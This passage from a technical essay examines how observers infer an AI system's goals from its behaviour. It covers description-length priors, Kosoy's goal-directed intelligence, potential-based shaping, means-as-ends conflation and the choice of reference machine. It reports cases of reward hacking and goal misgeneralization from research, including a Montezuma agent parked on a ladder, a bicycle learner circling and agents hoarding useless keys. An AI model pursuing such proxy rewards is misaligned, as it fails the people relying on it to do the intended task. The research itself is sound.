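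The result also depends on which speed prior the observer uses. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to weighting each program by 2^(−2ℓ)/t. This version counts the program length ℓ twice, which raises the device's total to 2 × 70 + 60 = 200 bits.

| How the device's cost is counted | Device cost | Goal counted once (50 bits) | Goal counted double (100 bits) | Goal counted triple (150 bits) |
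|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 70 bits | agent by 20 | device by 30 | device by 80 |
| Length plus log of time | 130 bits | agent by 80 | agent by 30 | device by 20 |
| Twice the length plus log of time | 200 bits | agent by 150 | agent by 100 | agent by 50 |

These figures assume that the device class contains nothing that takes fewer bits, which would be false for a short record. Storing a move takes 2 bits when there are four possibilities, so a list of fewer than about 65 moves would take less than 130 bits. A trained network could also take fewer bits than a planner if it found good moves quickly without needing too many weights.

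With Schmidhuber's original version, the doubled penalty fails because every bit of a rule counts twice, whether the rule is a device or part of a contrived goal. The lengths therefore cancel, and the contrived goal wins whenever log₂ t exceeds 2*b*. For the wall-follower, the two descriptions tie at 80 bits, and any longer running time favours "agent".

The penalty is arguably ad hoc. The definitions of agents and devices give no reason to choose two as the multiplier, and Orseau and colleagues offer it only as an example. The penalty also applies as heavily to ordinary goals as to contrived ones. With the variant Filan and colleagues study, the comparison can favor "agent" over the planner-based device only if the goal is shorter than *a* + log₂ t, which is 80 bits in the example. With a goal of 1,000 bits, it would favor the device unless planning took more than 2^980 steps. If human goals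 are anywhere near that complicated, a person who pursued them perfectly would be classified as a device. The maze experiments don't help choose a better multiplier, because they used neither the speed prior nor this penalty.

### If both sides pay

If agents are also penalized for time, which may seem fairer, the difference between agent and device is the same as with no time penalty. In the example, the agent's total would be 50 + 60 = 110 bits, with its goal counted once, and the device's would be 130. The difference of 20 bits is the length of the planner.

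Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar conclusion about planners and reward functions in an appendix. They measure a planner-reward pair by the combined length of its two programs plus the logarithm of the time needed to produce the policy from them. They also consider a harsher measure that adds the time itself. If the planner ignores its reward, the pair takes about as long as the policy alone, so it remains close to the minimum under both measures.

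A time penalty could affect the greedy planner more. To find the action with the highest reward, it has to evaluate the contrived reward function for every possible action, and each evaluation runs the policy again. With four actions, the time quadruples. That adds only 2 bits under the logarithmic measure but could add a prohibitive penalty under the harsher one. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the repetition by letting the planner read the reward function's source code. If the planner recognises the code as a wrapper around a policy, it runs the policy once and copies the answer. They only sketch the proof, and this part depends on access to the source code. But the pair with the indifferent planner doesn't need that access, so penalising both sides for computation time doesn't remove the problem.

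### Measuring what a policy adds to its goal

Kosoy takes a different approach to contrived goals. She accepts that they fit, but gives a policy no credit for bits that its goal already contains. Her measure, which she has called *goal-directed intelligence* and writes as g, has the following form:

g(π) = max over u, B of [ min K(π′) − K(u, B) ].

Here π is the system's policy, u is a candidate goal, and B is a candidate set of beliefs, in the form of a universal prior over environments. For each pair of u and B, the minimum is the length of the shortest policy π′ that scores at least as well as π on u according to B. The observer subtracts from this length the bits needed to describe u and B. The pair with the largest difference determines g.

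If u is a goal contrived to fit π, any policy that does as well must behave like π, so the shortest such policy is about as long as π. Describing u also requires describing π, so the difference between the two lengths is about zero. Dogmatic beliefs about "hell" fail for the same reason, since K(u, B) includes the description length of the beliefs. A goal that every action satisfies also fails, because a trivial policy such as "always go up" achieves it.

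In the earlier example, the goal takes 50 bits. Assume that the beliefs add almost nothing, that the system plays perfectly, and that no shorter policy does as well. If only length counts, the planner and the goal together form a policy of 70 bits, so the difference for this goal is 70 − 50 = 20, which is again the planner's length. A system that plans by brute force therefore gets a low g however well it plays, because a short program for exhaustive search works just as well as a sophisticated one.

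Kosoy treats this as a limitation of an idealised version and expects to replace K with a measure that allows for limited computation. If the measure also counts the logarithm of running time, the policy takes 130 bits and the difference rises to about 80, provided that checking the goal itself is quick. The contrived goal has to run the policy, so it also takes about 130 bits, and its difference stays at about zero. g therefore accounts for the computing time inside contrived goals without a multiplier. A long goal isn't a disadvantage either, as long as pursuing it well takes many more bits than stating it.

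The measure also works better than the 2018 formula for an average chess player. It compares the player only with policies that score at least as well, so the player needn't be near-optimal and blunders needn't be treated as uniformly random. Its value depends on how complicated a policy must be to play at that level. If time is ignored, g is small, because a short search program plays better than any human. If time is included, g can be large even for a weak player, provided that playing that well quickly takes a lot of knowledge.

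### How far g depends on the machine

According to Kosoy, changing the reference machine alters g by at most a constant. That constant is 2c, as with posterior odds, because g is a difference between two description lengths. The maximisation includes the prior that represents the system's beliefs, so that prior isn't tied to the observer's machine. This is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which relies on one fixed universal prior and which Leike and Hutter call "entirely subjective".

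For actual systems, though, the guarantee is useful only if c is small. Two 170-bit translators could shift g by up to 340 bits, which is much larger than a value of 20 or 80. If running time also counts, the bound may not even be constant, because a slowdown on the new machine adds to each program's total.

The dependence on the reference machine disappears when g is infinite, which means that no computable policy can do as well at the goal in question. Changing the machine shifts g by at most a constant, so all reference machines agree on which policies have infinite g. AIXI is one of them. A policy's g can't exceed its description length by more than a constant, so every computable policy has a finite g. The only systems whose status as agents doesn't depend on the machine are therefore uncomputable, and nobody could build them. However, Kosoy states that computable policies can have arbitrarily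 high g, and a shift of a few hundred bits would hardly matter when g is very high.

### Does a high g single out one goal?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a goal from behaviour, an observer needs assumptions about planners or rewards that go beyond simplicity and can't come from observation. Kosoy explicitly disagrees, arguing that a strongly goal-directed policy may be enough to reveal its goal.

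Part of the disagreement comes from the set of explanations each side allows. Kosoy's measure credits a policy only for scoring highly, which excludes planners that ignore their reward or seek the lowest score. If we reverse the sign of the goal in the example, the system's policy does about as badly as possible, nearly any simple policy matches it, and the difference is close to zero or negative. This settles the sign of the goal, which simplicity alone couldn't do in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework. It does so by assuming that systems pursue their goals instead of avoiding them, which is a very mild example of the kind of assumption about planners that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

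Even so, several goals might give a similar g. Kosoy doesn't expect a unique answer for every system, and remarks that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. She hopes the answer becomes stable as g increases. For the extreme case, she conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, with the same beliefs, then near any given history each function is a rescaled version of the other, with a constant added.

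Kosoy now says that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. A simple counterexample changes the utility function so that everything after an action the policy never chooses scores zero. This only makes the action less attractive, so the policy stays the same, but the two utility functions disagree about every history that begins with that action. One possible repair is to compare goals only on histories that the policy can produce. That would reveal little about what the system wants in the situations it always avoids, which is where an observer who sees only its behaviour most needs to know the goal.

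## Counting terminal goals by the same method

An observer who is sure that a system has goals can still ask how many of them it pursues for their own sake. The woman with the umbrella may want only to stay dry, or she may also like carrying an umbrella. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example in which the answer matters. An AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

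### Three code lengths for a key and a chest

A robot fetches a key, carries it to a locked chest and opens the chest. Its maze has 50 cells, and it either holds the key or doesn't, so it can be in 100 situations. The total code length of a hypothesis is the number of bits that describe it plus E, the number of bits that encode the record with its help:

- flat rule: K(rule) + E
- one terminal goal: K(planner) + K(chest) + E
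- two terminal goals: K(planner) + K(chest) + K(key) + K(w) + E

Here "chest" is a utility function that scores 1 for getting into the chest, and "key" scores 1 for getting the key. The weight w is the value of a key relative to a chest. E can differ between hypotheses. As in the balloon maze, the map does not count toward a hypothesis's complexity.

A flat rule that lists one of four moves for each situation takes 200 bits. Suppose the planner takes 60 bits and the chest goal takes 20, so the one-goal hypothesis takes 80. If the key goal takes 7 bits and its weight takes 3, the two-goal hypothesis takes 90. Three bits are enough to pick one of the eight values from 1/8 to 1 for the weight.

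The one-goal hypothesis doesn't mention the key. The planner works out from the map that a locked chest requires one, so fetching it is an instrumental goal and adds no bits. Chess is a more extreme case. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) points out that a reward of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for every other position is enough, and a player protects the queen only because that helps to win.

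As long as the robot always needs the key, both agent hypotheses predict the same actions and have the same E. The planner's length also cancels, so the difference is K(key) + K(w), or 10 bits. The odds are therefore about 1,000 to 1 for one goal after a single trip, and they are still 1,000 to 1 after a million trips. They come entirely from the prior. (Averaging over the eight weights, instead of naming one, would reduce the difference to 7 bits, because all eight weights predict the same trips.)

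### Opening the chest in advance

The observer can break the tie by opening the chest before the robot sets out. Suppose the key is two steps to the left, the open chest is two steps to the right, and the trial ends when the robot reaches the chest. A robot that wants only the chest goes right. A robot that also wants keys goes left first if the key is worth the delay. The detour adds four steps, and with a discount factor of 0.95 this lowers the value of the chest by 19 per cent. The detour is therefore worthwhile if the weight on keys is above 0.19, as is every weight on the list except 1/8.

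If the robot takes its best action 90 per cent of the time, it goes left with probability 0.9 under the two-goal hypothesis and 0.1 under the one-goal hypothesis. Each trip to the left therefore adds log₂(0.9/0.1) = log₂(9), or about 3.17 bits, of evidence for two goals. Four trips outweigh the 10-bit gap. Another observer, whose language needs 37 bits to describe the key goal, starts with a gap of 40 bits and needs 13 trips. From the fourth trip to the twelfth, the two observers report different numbers of goals. After the thirteenth, both report two goals, and further trips to the left add to the evidence for that count.

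These counts assume that the robot goes left every time. If it errs in one trial out of ten, the average is 2.54 bits per trial, and closing the two gaps takes about 4 and 16 trials.

Removing the chest instead of opening it is a much weaker test. A robot that wants only the chest then has nothing to gain from either direction and goes left half the time. Each trip to the key now gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, of evidence, and the observers need 12 and 48 trips. The best tests offer the robot an alternative it should prefer if it doesn't care about keys.

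The open-chest trials show only that w is probably above 0.19. To measure w more precisely, the observer can offer the robot a choice between a key and a gamble that leads to an open chest with probability p. If we ignore delays, the robot should choose the key when w is greater than p. Three well-chosen gambles are enough to identify one of the eight weights if the robot makes no mistakes.

### One function or two words

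After 13 trips to the left, both observers accept that the robot values keys. They may still disagree about how many goals it has, because "chest plus w times key" is a single utility function. Under the 2018 definition, each agent has one utility function, however many things that function rewards. An observer can also split one goal into two, since wanting to open the chest is the same as wanting to open it before noon and wanting to open it after noon, with equal weight.

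To count goals, an observer needs a list of basic goals. Suppose one language has the words "key" and "chest", and another has a single word, "loot", that covers both in the right proportion. The robot has two goals when described in the first language and one in the second. Both descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible test, so data can't show which count is right.

The vocabulary also affects which hypothesis is more probable before any observations. In the second language, wanting only the chest becomes "loot, but not keys". If "loot" takes 20 bits and the exception takes 10 more, the observer starts out believing that the robot values keys, at odds of about 1,000 to 1. Reversing that belief then takes four trips straight to an open chest.

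The same ambiguity arises when researchers infer the goals of language models. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared outputs from models trained to avoid toxic text with outputs from versions without that training. To explain the difference, they looked for a reward function that was a weighted sum of features a neural network computes from the text. They computed a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single best answer, and this distribution narrowed over five rounds of data.

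Suppose two of the features measured keys and chests, and the method gave each a weight of 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same reward has a weight of 1.41 on one new feature and 0 on the other. Bou and colleagues give every weight the same bell-shaped prior centred on zero, and rotation doesn't change that prior. The exact calculation would therefore make the same predictions with one non-zero weight as with two. More data can narrow the estimates of the weights without determining how many goals they represent. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that poor features can hide the structure of a task, so even the inferred reward depends on the choice of features.

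Tests distinguish a robot that values keys and chests separately from one that values only the complete pair, even though the phrase "keys and chests" could describe what either robot values.

| What the robot wants | Chest locked | Chest open | Chest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chest only | key, then chest | straight to the chest | no preference |
| Keys and chests separately | key, then chest | key first | takes the key |
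| The complete pair only | key, then chest | key first | no preference |

If the chest is removed, the robot that values keys separately still takes the key, while the robot that wants the pair has no reason to. Tests can therefore show what the robot would give up for a key alone, a chest alone, or both. The results don't depend on whether the observer's language has one word for the combination or two.

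### The triangle that turned around

In the balloon maze, one triangle set off towards the blue balloon and then turned towards the green one. Orseau and colleagues' switching prior models this as a change of goal. But the triangle might have wanted both balloons all along, or had a single ordered goal, such as visiting the place where it turned and then going to the green balloon.

The hypothesis that the triangle wanted both balloons all along fits its behavior poorly. On a fixed map with a constant discount factor, if going to the blue balloon first is the best plan at the start, it remains the best plan as the triangle approaches that balloon. Under this hypothesis, turning away would be the first of a series of mistakes.

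The ordered goal fits perfectly. Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows it as one utility function, because such functions can score whole histories. Their maze experiment excludes it, because its states record only the triangle's current row and column, not where it has been.

If the maze has about 60 open cells, naming the turning point takes about 6 bits and naming the green balloon takes 2, or about 8 in total. Describing a change of mind takes about 10 bits if the run has 60 steps, with 2 for each balloon and 6 for the step at which the triangle turns. The observer also has to add to each total the bits needed to express "first this, then that" or "changes its mind" in the chosen language. Those bits could easily reverse a 2-bit difference, so the observer can't decide between the two explanations from a single run.

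A second run from the same starting point would help distinguish the ordered goal from a change of mind. The ordered goal predicts the same detour again, so describing it takes no more bits. The change-of-mind hypothesis needs about 10 more bits each time the detour recurs. If the triangle instead goes straight to a balloon, much of that path counts as mistakes under the ordered goal.

### Bonuses that cancel out

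A system can also receive a reward for getting a key without this having any effect on its behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that designers add to a reward function to help a system learn faster. They gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and added a bonus for each move from a state s to a state s′:

F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

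Here γ is the system's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that this *potential-based reward shaping* leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

Suppose the potential is 3 while the robot holds a key and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The bonuses are then:

- 0.9 × 3 − 0 = +2.7 for picking up the key
- 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 for each further step with the key
- 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 for the step on which the robot uses up the key

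If the robot picks up the key, carries it for two steps and then uses it up, the discounted total is 2.7 − 0.27 − 0.243 − 2.187 = 0. If it keeps the key forever, the later penalties add up to −2.7 and the total is again 0. Never touching the key also gives 0. The reward for picking up a key therefore gives the robot no more reason to do so than before.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, explains why this works in general. The bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The differences between the values also stay the same, so a system that chooses by softmax behaves as before too. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) notes that the set of optimal policies stays the same however actions affect the environment. Opening the chest, moving the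 key or redesigning the maze therefore can't reveal the bonus. Only the prior can separate a robot with the bonus from one without it, and a simplicity prior will normally favour leaving the bonus out.

Watching the system learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A reward for holding a key can therefore be indistinguishable from an initial expectation that holding a key will lead to reward.

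The cancellation works only if the formula uses the system's own discount factor. If the robot's discount factor were 0.99 and the bonus still used 0.9, keeping the key forever would give a total bonus of about −27, and tests could show the robot avoiding keys.

Tests can also find a plain bonus, which the system keeps even if it reverses the step that earned it. In Klassen's example, a system moves along a row of positions towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. A designer adds 3 for every step forward. One step forward and one back now earn 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the system can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position, the step back subtracts 3, and the round trip earns −2, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which a learner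 riding a simulated bicycle had the same problem. The designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

In one standard setting, an agent chooses by softmax in a known environment with a known discount factor, and its behaviour leaves mainly potential-based bonuses undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 result for this setting: two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities in every state can differ only by such a bonus. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows for changes to the reward in situations the system never reaches, the same kind of freedom that made Kosoy's conjecture fail.

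Whether a new environment helps depends on which reward functions the observer considers. If rewards can depend on the state a move leads to, as in F, the bonus stays hidden in every environment. If rewards can depend only on the current state and action, a bonus has to use the average potential of the next state. That average depends on the environment, so a bonus that cancels out in one maze may affect behaviour in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that earlier researchers reduced the ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

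These results assume that the observer already knows how the system plans and how it models the world. *Math for AI safety* notes that without this knowledge, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour.

### When a reward treats means as ends

An observer who wrongly lists the key as a terminal goal may predict the robot's usual trips perfectly. The mistake becomes serious if someone then trains another system to pursue the inferred goals. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states:

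1. In the *common state* the reward is 0. Trying to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
2. The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move on.
3. The *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. The system then returns to the common state.

With an ε of 1/15 and an M of 20, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. The cycle earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average.

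Suppose the designer's reward function mistakenly assigns b instead of −1 to the instrumental goal. Staying there earns b per step, while the full cycle averages (b + 20)/17 per step, so staying is better if b is greater than 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the terminal goal. A system that optimises this mistaken reward then stays at the instrumental goal forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. If the common state lasted 100 steps on average, a mistaken reward of just over a hundredth of M would be enough.

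Their general result concerns rewards that mix the true reward r with the value V, which measures how much future reward, relative to the average, the system can expect from a state. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the mistaken reward is

(1 − β) × r + β × V,

where β is the *degree of conflation*. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed minimum β, however small, the system ends up with the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), shows that with a β of at least 0.1, an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough. These limits are cautious. With the values of 20 and 1/15 used above, a β of about 0.13 already produces the bad result.

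Potential-based shaping can use the same V harmlessly. It rewards the system for moving to a more valuable state and subtracts that reward when the system leaves. The mixed reward adds V at every step, so the system can collect it repeatedly by staying where it is.

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make such mistakes dangerous. Some states have high rewards but the system can't visit them often, and others have high value and are easy to revisit but have rewards well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real environments.

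A 2018 experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to cross a ladder to get a key, illustrates the problem. An agent trained on a reward function inferred from human feedback climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The inferred reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, although the real game gives no points for standing on it.

The two conditions also suggest testing the robot by letting it pick up keys repeatedly while the chest opens only once. A robot whose only goal is the chest would soon ignore the keys, while one with a plain bonus for each key would keep collecting them.

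### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and colleagues also explain how a standard method of learning rewards can confuse means with ends. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. The method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each clip, but people also care about what is likely to happen next. For example, someone who wants keys only to open chests still prefers the clip that ends with a key in hand.

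In the theorem, each clip shows a single step from the same starting state, and the person's choices depend on the rewards in the clip plus the value of the final state. With unlimited data, the standard method learns V plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, this leads to the worst result whenever M is above about 1.08.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) had earlier proposed a remedy. Its method assumes that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, the sum of its rewards plus V for its final state. It fits r and V to the choices, with r representing the person's goals and V what they expect to happen next. These expectations may be wrong, as long as the person judges a clip by the future they imagine following it and some technical conditions hold. The paper proves that if r and V together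 account for all the person's choices between clips, r also gives the person's preferences between complete futures.

The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot couldn't go through walls. The other believed that it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and therefore placed a high value on all the corners. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same single goal from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. A method that attributed all the choices to rewards would have counted the other corners among the second person's goals.

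The simulated people followed exactly the choice rule the method assumed, so the test was easy. Marklund and Van Roy also show that the method still works if people consider only the rewards within the clips, since V can then be zero everywhere. But it can fail if people score each action by comparing it with the one they wrongly believe is best. The recovered goals, and therefore their number, depend on the assumed choice rule.

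Asking people to compare clips can reveal things that watching them act cannot. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus over a clip adds up to the potential of the final state minus that of the first. The fitted V can absorb the part that depends on the final state, but the part that depends on the first state would affect choices between clips that start in different places. Watching a system act can't reveal that part, because the system never chooses where it starts.

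### Keys in tests of trained systems

Researchers have run versions of the key-and-chest test on trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded for each chest it opened. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

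The paper describes this agent as having one simple objective, to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar environment, defines the mistaken goal as a reward for both keys and chests. The first description sounds like one goal and the second like two, but both predict that the agent will take long detours to collect useless keys.

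The 2025 paper also shows how much the choice of test matters. Most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests clearly separate a system whose only terminal goal is collecting chests from one whose terminal goals include both chests and keys. Most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguish them, though the system with both goals collects keys somewhat earlier than it should.

A language model gave a less clear result. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze,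 which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

The same calculation applies to these results if we treat each run as one two-way choice and allow any error rate below a half. If we assume that fetching the key in the maze without a door meant a detour, the hypothesis that the model valued keys enough to take it does about 38 bits worse than the hypothesis that it didn't. Only a language that favoured the key goal very strongly could reverse this, and more runs with similar results would require an even stronger bias.

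The two-route maze tests for a weaker preference, since taking the key there requires no detour. Over 100 runs, assuming a preference for the key does about 6 bits better than assuming the model takes each route half the time. An observer whose language takes 10 bits to describe the key goal and its weight still reports one goal, while an observer whose language takes 3 bits reports two. At the same rate, the first observer would need about 50 more runs to reach the point of reporting two. The conclusion that the model wouldn't usually go out of its way for a useless key is therefore fairly stable, but whether the observer reports a second, weaker goal still depends on the language.

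Even a clear preference for the key might not be a terminal goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't always suppress this association. The model may also represent the maze incorrectly. In mazes without keys, they reconstructed its representation of the maze from its internal activations, and on average 58 per cent of its non-optimal moves were optimal for that representation. An observer who sees only the moves could mistake such an error for an additional goal.

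*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating all the reward functions that fit a model's behaviour, so that developers can bound how likely the model is to act harmfully in untested conditions. For the robot that has only ever met locked chests, these would include a reward function for the chest alone and one for both the chest and the key. The developer would then know that the robot might either go for the key or ignore it when the chest is open, without having to decide how many goals the robot has.

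## Proposals for choosing a machine, and whether the verdict can be objective

If there were one correct reference machine, observers could settle the part of their disagreement that comes from counting bits in different languages. Several researchers have looked for such a machine, or for a way to do without one.

### Machines that imitate one another

The simplest proposal is to admit only machines that have short translators to one another. If the translation constant between any two machines in a family is at most 5 bits, a verdict with a margin of more than 10 bits on one machine holds on all of them.

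But this rule doesn't pick out a single family. Suppose a goal takes about 40 bits to describe on every machine in the family, and a device takes about 200. If we alter each machine so that it prints the device's description wherever it used to print the goal's, and vice versa, the altered machines can imitate one another with the same translators as the originals. They therefore form an equally close family, but on them the goal takes about 200 bits and the device about 40.

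Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proved a general result of this kind while pursuing the more ambitious idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. He contrasts an ordinary "nice" machine with a "bad" one, which is built like the verdict-reversing machine in the earlier example but has a one-bit name for a string of a million coin tosses. The bad machine needs only one bit to imitate the nice one, while the nice one needs about a million bits to imitate the bad one.

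Müller turned this asymmetry into a random walk. After a universal machine reads the first bit of its program, the way it treats the remaining bits amounts to a new machine. At least one of the two possible first bits leads to a machine that is still universal. The walk moves to that machine, or to either one with equal probability if both are universal, and repeats. It always goes straight from the bad machine to the nice one, but gets back only if about a million steps go one particular way. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine (a *stationary distribution*), those shares could serve as natural weights. Averaging over machines with these weights would then give a prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

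However, the walk never settles. Müller built an endless chain of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits, then turns into an ordinary universal machine if they are all 0 and into the next machine in the chain otherwise. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂ and 1/8 at M₃, so the chance of never leaving is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29 per cent. Because the walk can continue along the chain for ever, its long-run share of time at every machine is zero.

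Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set resets to a universal machine U whenever a certain short word appears in its input. If the word is two bits long, the set's version of U gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But someone has to choose U, so the weights still depend on the kind of choice they were meant to replace.

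Müller also proved that if a set of machines has a stationary distribution, applying any computable permutation to the outputs of all its machines gives another set that has one. Swapping the goal and the device is one such permutation. He interprets these permutations as renaming the things the outputs describe. For example, one physicist might record the state of a box of gas with the positions first and another with the velocities first, and the same state could then have two different complexities. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

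His theorems cover only the random walk, and the wider conclusion rests on an argument from the same ambiguity. That argument seems persuasive for goals and devices. The bad machine can be recognized because imitation needs a much shorter translator in one direction than in the other. But a machine and its swapped counterpart need equally long translators to imitate each other, so each looks contrived relative to the other.

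### Averaging over machines

An observer could still choose weights for the machines. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies averages of the machines' universal priors, weighted by a *hyperprior*, or prior over machines.

Averaging over two machines can give almost the same result as using only one of them. In an earlier example, a device took 200 bits and a goal took 40 on the ordinary machine U. On V, which had a one-bit name for the device, they took 1 and 41. If U and V each get half the weight, the device's average weight is about 2^(−2) and the goal's is about 2^(−40.4), so "device" leads by 38.4 bits, almost as much as on V alone. For the goal to lead, as it does on U, the weight on V has to be below about one in 550 billion. An observer who weights machines by their description length on U will give V far less than that, since V takes about 200 bits to describe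 there, but an observer who measures description length on V will not give V so little weight.

Young proved that averaging universal priors under a hyperprior gives back the same class of priors. Any universal prior, however odd, is the exact average under some hyperprior. The hyperprior used in the proof puts nearly all its weight on a slightly adjusted copy of the odd prior and spreads the rest over the whole list, so that the adjustments cancel out. An observer therefore has as much freedom in choosing a hyperprior as in choosing a machine.

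One advantage of a hyperprior is that an observer can update it on many separate records. Young's bound on its total excess error doesn't grow with the number of records, so the average excess error per record falls to zero. Suppose an observer has watched several robots from the same maker, and language A encodes each robot's behaviour in 10 fewer bits than language B. Each robot multiplies the odds in favour of A by about a thousand, so four robots outweigh an initial preference of 39 bits for B. The vocabulary for judging the next robot would then rest partly on evidence. But this evidence only favours languages that predict better. If one language has short names for goals and another has equally short names for rules that yield the same behaviour, both predict equally well, and watching more robots won't show which to prefer.

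### Background knowledge and an agreed machine

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving a predictor background knowledge before it sees the data. For example, two predictors with different machines might both process an encyclopaedia first. Most of the loss from a poor choice of machine would occur during that step, so the two should then make similar predictions about the robot's record. Rathmanner and Hutter also discuss whether some machines are more natural than others, but Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes that discussion as inconclusive.

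Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that a predictor can use background knowledge in two ways. It can treat the background as the earlier part of the sequence it is predicting, or consult it while predicting a new sequence. Suppose the background is a long run of 0s. If the predictor treats the next bit as a continuation, the probability it gives to a 1 shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If it only consults the run, that probability stays above a fixed positive level. Similarly, an observer who has watched a thousand thermostats might reach very different odds for the next system depending on whether they treat it as one more in the series or as a new case.

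Their own proposal uses the reference book. Everyone agrees on one small universal machine as a *Schelling point*, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Each observer then adds a store of background data, which may include interpreters for any languages they like. A description can point to something in the store instead of spelling it out. For example, "Text of Hamlet" describes the whole play to a reader who knows where to find it. Simplicity then means how easily an observer can get to something from the data they already have.

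This could resolve some disputes. Suppose a roboticist's language describes a wall-following rule in 8 bits and a rival goal in 60, while an economist's language takes 60 bits for the rule and 8 for the goal. The first language favors the rule by 52 bits, and the second favors the goal by the same amount. If both observers use the agreed machine and store both languages on it, a description can begin with one bit that selects the language. The rule and the goal then take 9 bits each, so the verdict depends on the record rather than on either observer's language.

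The tie lasts only as long as the observers agree on what to store. A third observer might bring a language with an even shorter name for the rule. The observers would also have to keep the record itself out of the store. Otherwise, if someone had posted the triangle's 25 moves online, a device could replay them using only a pointer to them.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival predictor can beat theirs by no more than the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant that depends on the agreed machine. They expect that a good choice of machine can keep such constants small. Their theorem assumes that predictors assign probabilities and are scored in bits on each output, as in the agent-or-device comparison. But it only limits how much worse the predictions can be, and doesn't determine whether a goal or a rule produces them.

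### Claiming only what holds on every machine

A more cautious approach is to choose no machine and assert only what is true on all of them. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), Müller defends a theory that works this way and McQueen criticises it. In this theory, an observer is fundamentally a pattern of bits, and a universal prior gives the chances of what the observer will experience next. The theory's predictions are those that hold for every universal machine, provided the machine stays the same as more bits arrive. McQueen and Müller compare this to physics calculations that are valid when some quantity is small, although "small" has no exact definition. The theory therefore doesn't quite supply numerical probabilities.

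This requirement would forbid every agent-or-device verdict on a finite record, because some machine reverses each of them. It would still allow Kosoy's classification of policies with infinite goal-directed intelligence, and claims about the long run. For example, if a goal keeps predicting better than a rule by half a bit per step, its odds against that rule grow without limit on every machine. Neither helps with a record of only 25 moves. A practical compromise is to require agreement on a stated list of machines instead of on all of them.

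### Whether more data would bring agreement

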